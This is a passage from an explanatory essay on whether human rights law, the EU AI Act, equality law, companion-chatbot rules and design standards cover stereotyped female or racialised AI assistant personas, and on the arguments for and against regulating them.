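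Two parts of the draft would help critics of female assistants. It defines stereotypes to include images and representations, so a persona could count as one. It also treats "positive" stereotypes as harmful, which matters because people often hold flattering beliefs about female agents, for example that they are warm and cooperative. The draft also calls every gender stereotype a violation of women's rights because all of them contribute to discrimination. That causal claim is much stronger than the experiments on service agents support.

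CEDAW does not cover men of colour or race in general. The nearest equivalent for race is the UN convention against racial discrimination, which requires states to combat racial prejudice through teaching, culture and information. Like CEDAW, it leaves the choice of measures to governments.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act, amended in July 2026, bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties on high-risk uses and requires transparency in certain other cases. Stereotyping alone does not put a persona in any of these categories.

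The amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans manipulation only if a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A warm female voice may make customers more trusting, but a company that picks it because customers like it has not necessarily deceived them. Paying slightly too much for a phone contract is also unlikely to count as significant harm.

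A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it does not list gender or race. The maker of a flirtatious persona that talked lonely pensioners out of their savings could be in breach, but so could the maker of a brusque male persona that did the same. Vijeyarasa, writing on the UTS website, agrees that the bans do not cover stereotyping or normalising verbal abuse, but says they would cover an assistant that distorted people's behaviour and promoted dangerous conduct.

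The Act may restrict companies' ability to give customers a chatbot that matches their race. A company that guessed each customer's race from their face or voice could break the ban on using biometric data to infer race, but it could avoid this by letting customers choose their chatbot. The ban does not cover inferring sex, so it does not stop a company from guessing a caller's gender and adjusting the chatbot's manner to suit.

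Since 2 December 2026, the date given in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the Act has also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the first ban is meant to protect individuals, "in particular women", and does not cover material that shows no identifiable person. The sexualised companion Ani is an invented character, so that ban does not protect her or women in general from the way she is portrayed.

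The EU took a broader view where children are concerned. It counts wholly synthetic abuse material as a threat to them, partly because systems that produce it risk "normalising" sexual violence. EU lawmakers therefore accept that a depiction of no real person can cause harm by making something seem normal. Child abuse material is a far graver subject than a voice assistant's cheerful tone, and the comparison gives critics of such assistants a precedent for their kind of reasoning but not for their conclusion.

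### High-risk uses and disclosure

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it does. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk list includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The July amendment postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Johanna would normally be high-risk if she screened job applications but not if she only booked meetings, and giving her Johan's voice would not change either classification.

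The amendment also narrowed the rules for AI built into products. A system that only provides assistance or convenience does not count as performing a safety function, so a talking assistant does not become high-risk just because it is installed in a car.

Even for high-risk systems, the rules on bias cover harm to people, such as wrongly rejecting female job applicants. They do not clearly cover users' prejudices about the tool itself. For other systems, a new article allows companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases. The article expressly does not require companies to look for these biases, as Osborne Clarke's text shows.

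The transparency rules do apply to ordinary service agents. Providers must ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone it. EU law thus requires something close to what UNESCO advised on announcements, but does not adopt its advice on defaults.

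Telling users that they are talking to an AI probably does little to reduce stereotyping, because participants in several experiments stereotyped computers and bots they knew were machines. For example, an assistant that introduces itself in a woman's voice as "Emma, your AI helper" complies with the disclosure rule but still presents itself as a female helper.

Article 95 of the Act comes closest to addressing the critics' concern. It encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct, which may include assessing and preventing an AI system's negative impact on gender equality. A company could include a rule about default voices in its code but is not required to.

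According to UTS, Canada requires gender-based impact assessments for government systems but not for private ones, and Australia intends to rely on its existing laws.

### Why equality law protects customers

Equality law predates the AI rules and governs how businesses treat people. A 2004 EU directive forbids businesses to treat customers less favourably because of their sex when supplying goods and services. A 2000 directive does the same for racial or ethnic origin, and Britain's Equality Act has similar rules.

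A woman who asks Alexa for the weather gets the same forecast as a man, so the business has not treated her worse than another customer. Alexa itself has no rights to infringe. Women who object to what the voice suggests about them therefore have no obvious claim. The 2004 directive also excludes the content of media and advertising, where most commercial depictions of women appear.

The law would be relevant if an agent treated its customers differently, for example if a phone system understood women less well than men, or a chatbot gave women friendlier but less accurate answers. An agent could also give rise to a harassment claim. Harassment includes unwanted conduct related to sex that violates someone's dignity and creates a degrading environment. An ordinary female voice would not meet that definition, but an employee who had to work all day beside a crudely sexualised assistant might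 have a case against her employer, though this is untested.

In one case, European equality law came close to punishing a message. A director of Feryn, a Belgian company that installed doors, said publicly that it would not hire immigrants as fitters because customers did not want them in their homes. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that the statement was direct discrimination, even though no rejected applicant had come forward. The court reasoned that such a statement would deter people from applying, so to use the case against a female AI assistant, critics would have to show that the assistant deters women from something, such as applying for technical jobs.

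The same gap appears with Luda, a South Korean chatbot. Vijeyarasa writes that users manipulated it into answering as an obedient "sex slave", and that some people online called this a "crime without a victim". The country's privacy regulator penalised Luda's maker in 2021, but for misusing real people's private messages to build the chatbot.

### Rules on companions and humanlike AI

Recent American laws on AI companions address deception and danger to users. New York requires companies to remind people regularly that a companion is not human, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires protections for children, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. Neither law regulates a companion's gender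 or race.

California's law also leaves out most service agents. It exempts bots used only for customer service, as well as smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke emotional responses. The law would therefore cover Ani but not a bank's chatbot. An assistant like Alexa+ could lose the exemption if it became more of a companion.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to take measures against discrimination on grounds including gender and ethnicity when they choose training data, design models and provide services. As in Europe, this requirement mainly concerns how systems treat people. In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed further rules for humanlike AI that interacts with users emotionally. The proposal included reminders that the user is talking to a machine, a prompt to pause after two hours of continuous use, and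 a ban on emotional manipulation. It was designed to limit users' attachment to a persona, regardless of which group the persona resembled.

### Technical standards

Some voluntary engineering standards could apply to a persona. IEEE 7003, published by an engineering association, sets out a process for dealing with bias in algorithms. Developers identify who might be affected, check whether their data represent those people, record their decisions in a "bias profile" and keep monitoring the system after release. A team could use this process to test whether its model becomes more deferential when it plays an Asian man. The standard is less useful for choosing a recorded voice, because any bias would come from the casting, not from an algorithm.

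BS 8611 is a British guide to the ethical design of robots, first published in 2016. It extends ordinary safety assessment to "ethical hazards", which designers are supposed to identify and reduce as they do physical ones. These include deception, unnecessary anthropomorphism and a lack of respect for cultural diversity. A caricatured accent would be an example of the last, and a receptionist robot with a waist and eyelashes might count as unnecessary anthropomorphism. But the guide only makes recommendations, and designers have to judge for themselves what is unnecessary.

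Buyers can make such standards binding on suppliers by contract. A hospital that orders fifty robots could require the supplier to follow BS 8611 and show how it chose the robots' appearance. If the supplier failed to do either, the hospital would have a contractual remedy.

### The case for regulating personas

One argument is scale. According to UTS, there were more than 8 billion voice assistants in 2024, more than one for every person on Earth. (Blakemore gives a similar figure for the number of people who would use them, which would exceed the world's population.) Many of these assistants sit unused on phones, but a single decision about a default still reaches a very large number of homes. Even if the default shifted each user's attitudes only slightly, the total effect could be considerable, and changing the default costs the company little.

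Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the stereotype. Naim Zirau, who has studied assistants' voices, told Blakemore that in the end "what people look for is what increases engagement". If a rule applied to every company, a firm could drop the stereotype without risking losing customers to its rivals.

Vijeyarasa argues that voluntary codes cannot change entrenched norms. She wants the law to class gendered harm as high-risk, require gender-based impact assessments and make companies show that they have minimised harm, with penalties if they fail. Apple dropped its default voice without a law requiring it, but Amazon kept one, which suggests that not all companies will change voluntarily.

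Her proposal to treat gendered harm as high-risk seems excessive for most assistants. The EU's high-risk duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, make sense for software that decides who gets a loan, but would be a heavy burden for the maker of a speaker that plays songs. An impact assessment would be more proportionate, provided that it required data, because a general statement of commitment to equality would be nearly worthless. For example, a company could have to publish how often users abused each voice, which only the company can know.

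### The case against

The main objection is that there is little evidence of harm to people. The few experiments on spillover found small or inconsistent effects. A government can act before it has proof, particularly if the measure costs little, but weak evidence is a poor basis for penalties. Supporters whose case rests on expressive harm don't need this evidence, but they would be asking the state to punish a company for what its product conveys.

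A ban on submissive female personas would be especially difficult to defend in the United States. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law against selling violent video games to children, partly because the state had not shown that the games made children aggressive. Courts would probably demand the same kind of proof for a ban on personas. They are usually more willing to accept rules that make companies disclose plain facts, which may be one reason lawmakers have concentrated on disclosure. European countries have more freedom to restrict expression, as long as the restriction is proportionate.

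It is also unclear who would decide which voices are neutral. Participants in a study by Zirau's team assigned a gender even to a gender-neutral voice, as did most of Mooshammer and Etzrodt's listeners, so people might not hear a voice as neutral even if the law required it to be. If regulators instead banned feminine voices from service roles to promote equality, they would remove women's voices from millions of products.

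Britain's advertising regulator already makes such judgements. Since June 2019 the industry's code has barred gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence. That August the regulator banned a cream cheese advert in which two distracted fathers left their babies on a restaurant's conveyor belt, because it suggested that men cannot look after children. The advertiser said it had chosen fathers to avoid the stereotype that childcare is for mothers. Such decisions require a choice between reasonable interpretations, and a regulator would have far more to assess in what an assistant says than in a short advert.

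A rule requiring companies to offer a choice of voices, with none selected in advance, would avoid most of these objections. It would not ban any persona or require an official to define neutrality, and Apple has shown that it is practical. Weaker evidence of harm would also be enough to justify it, because the burden would be so small. But like Apple's set-up screen, it would leave the outcome to customers' preferences.
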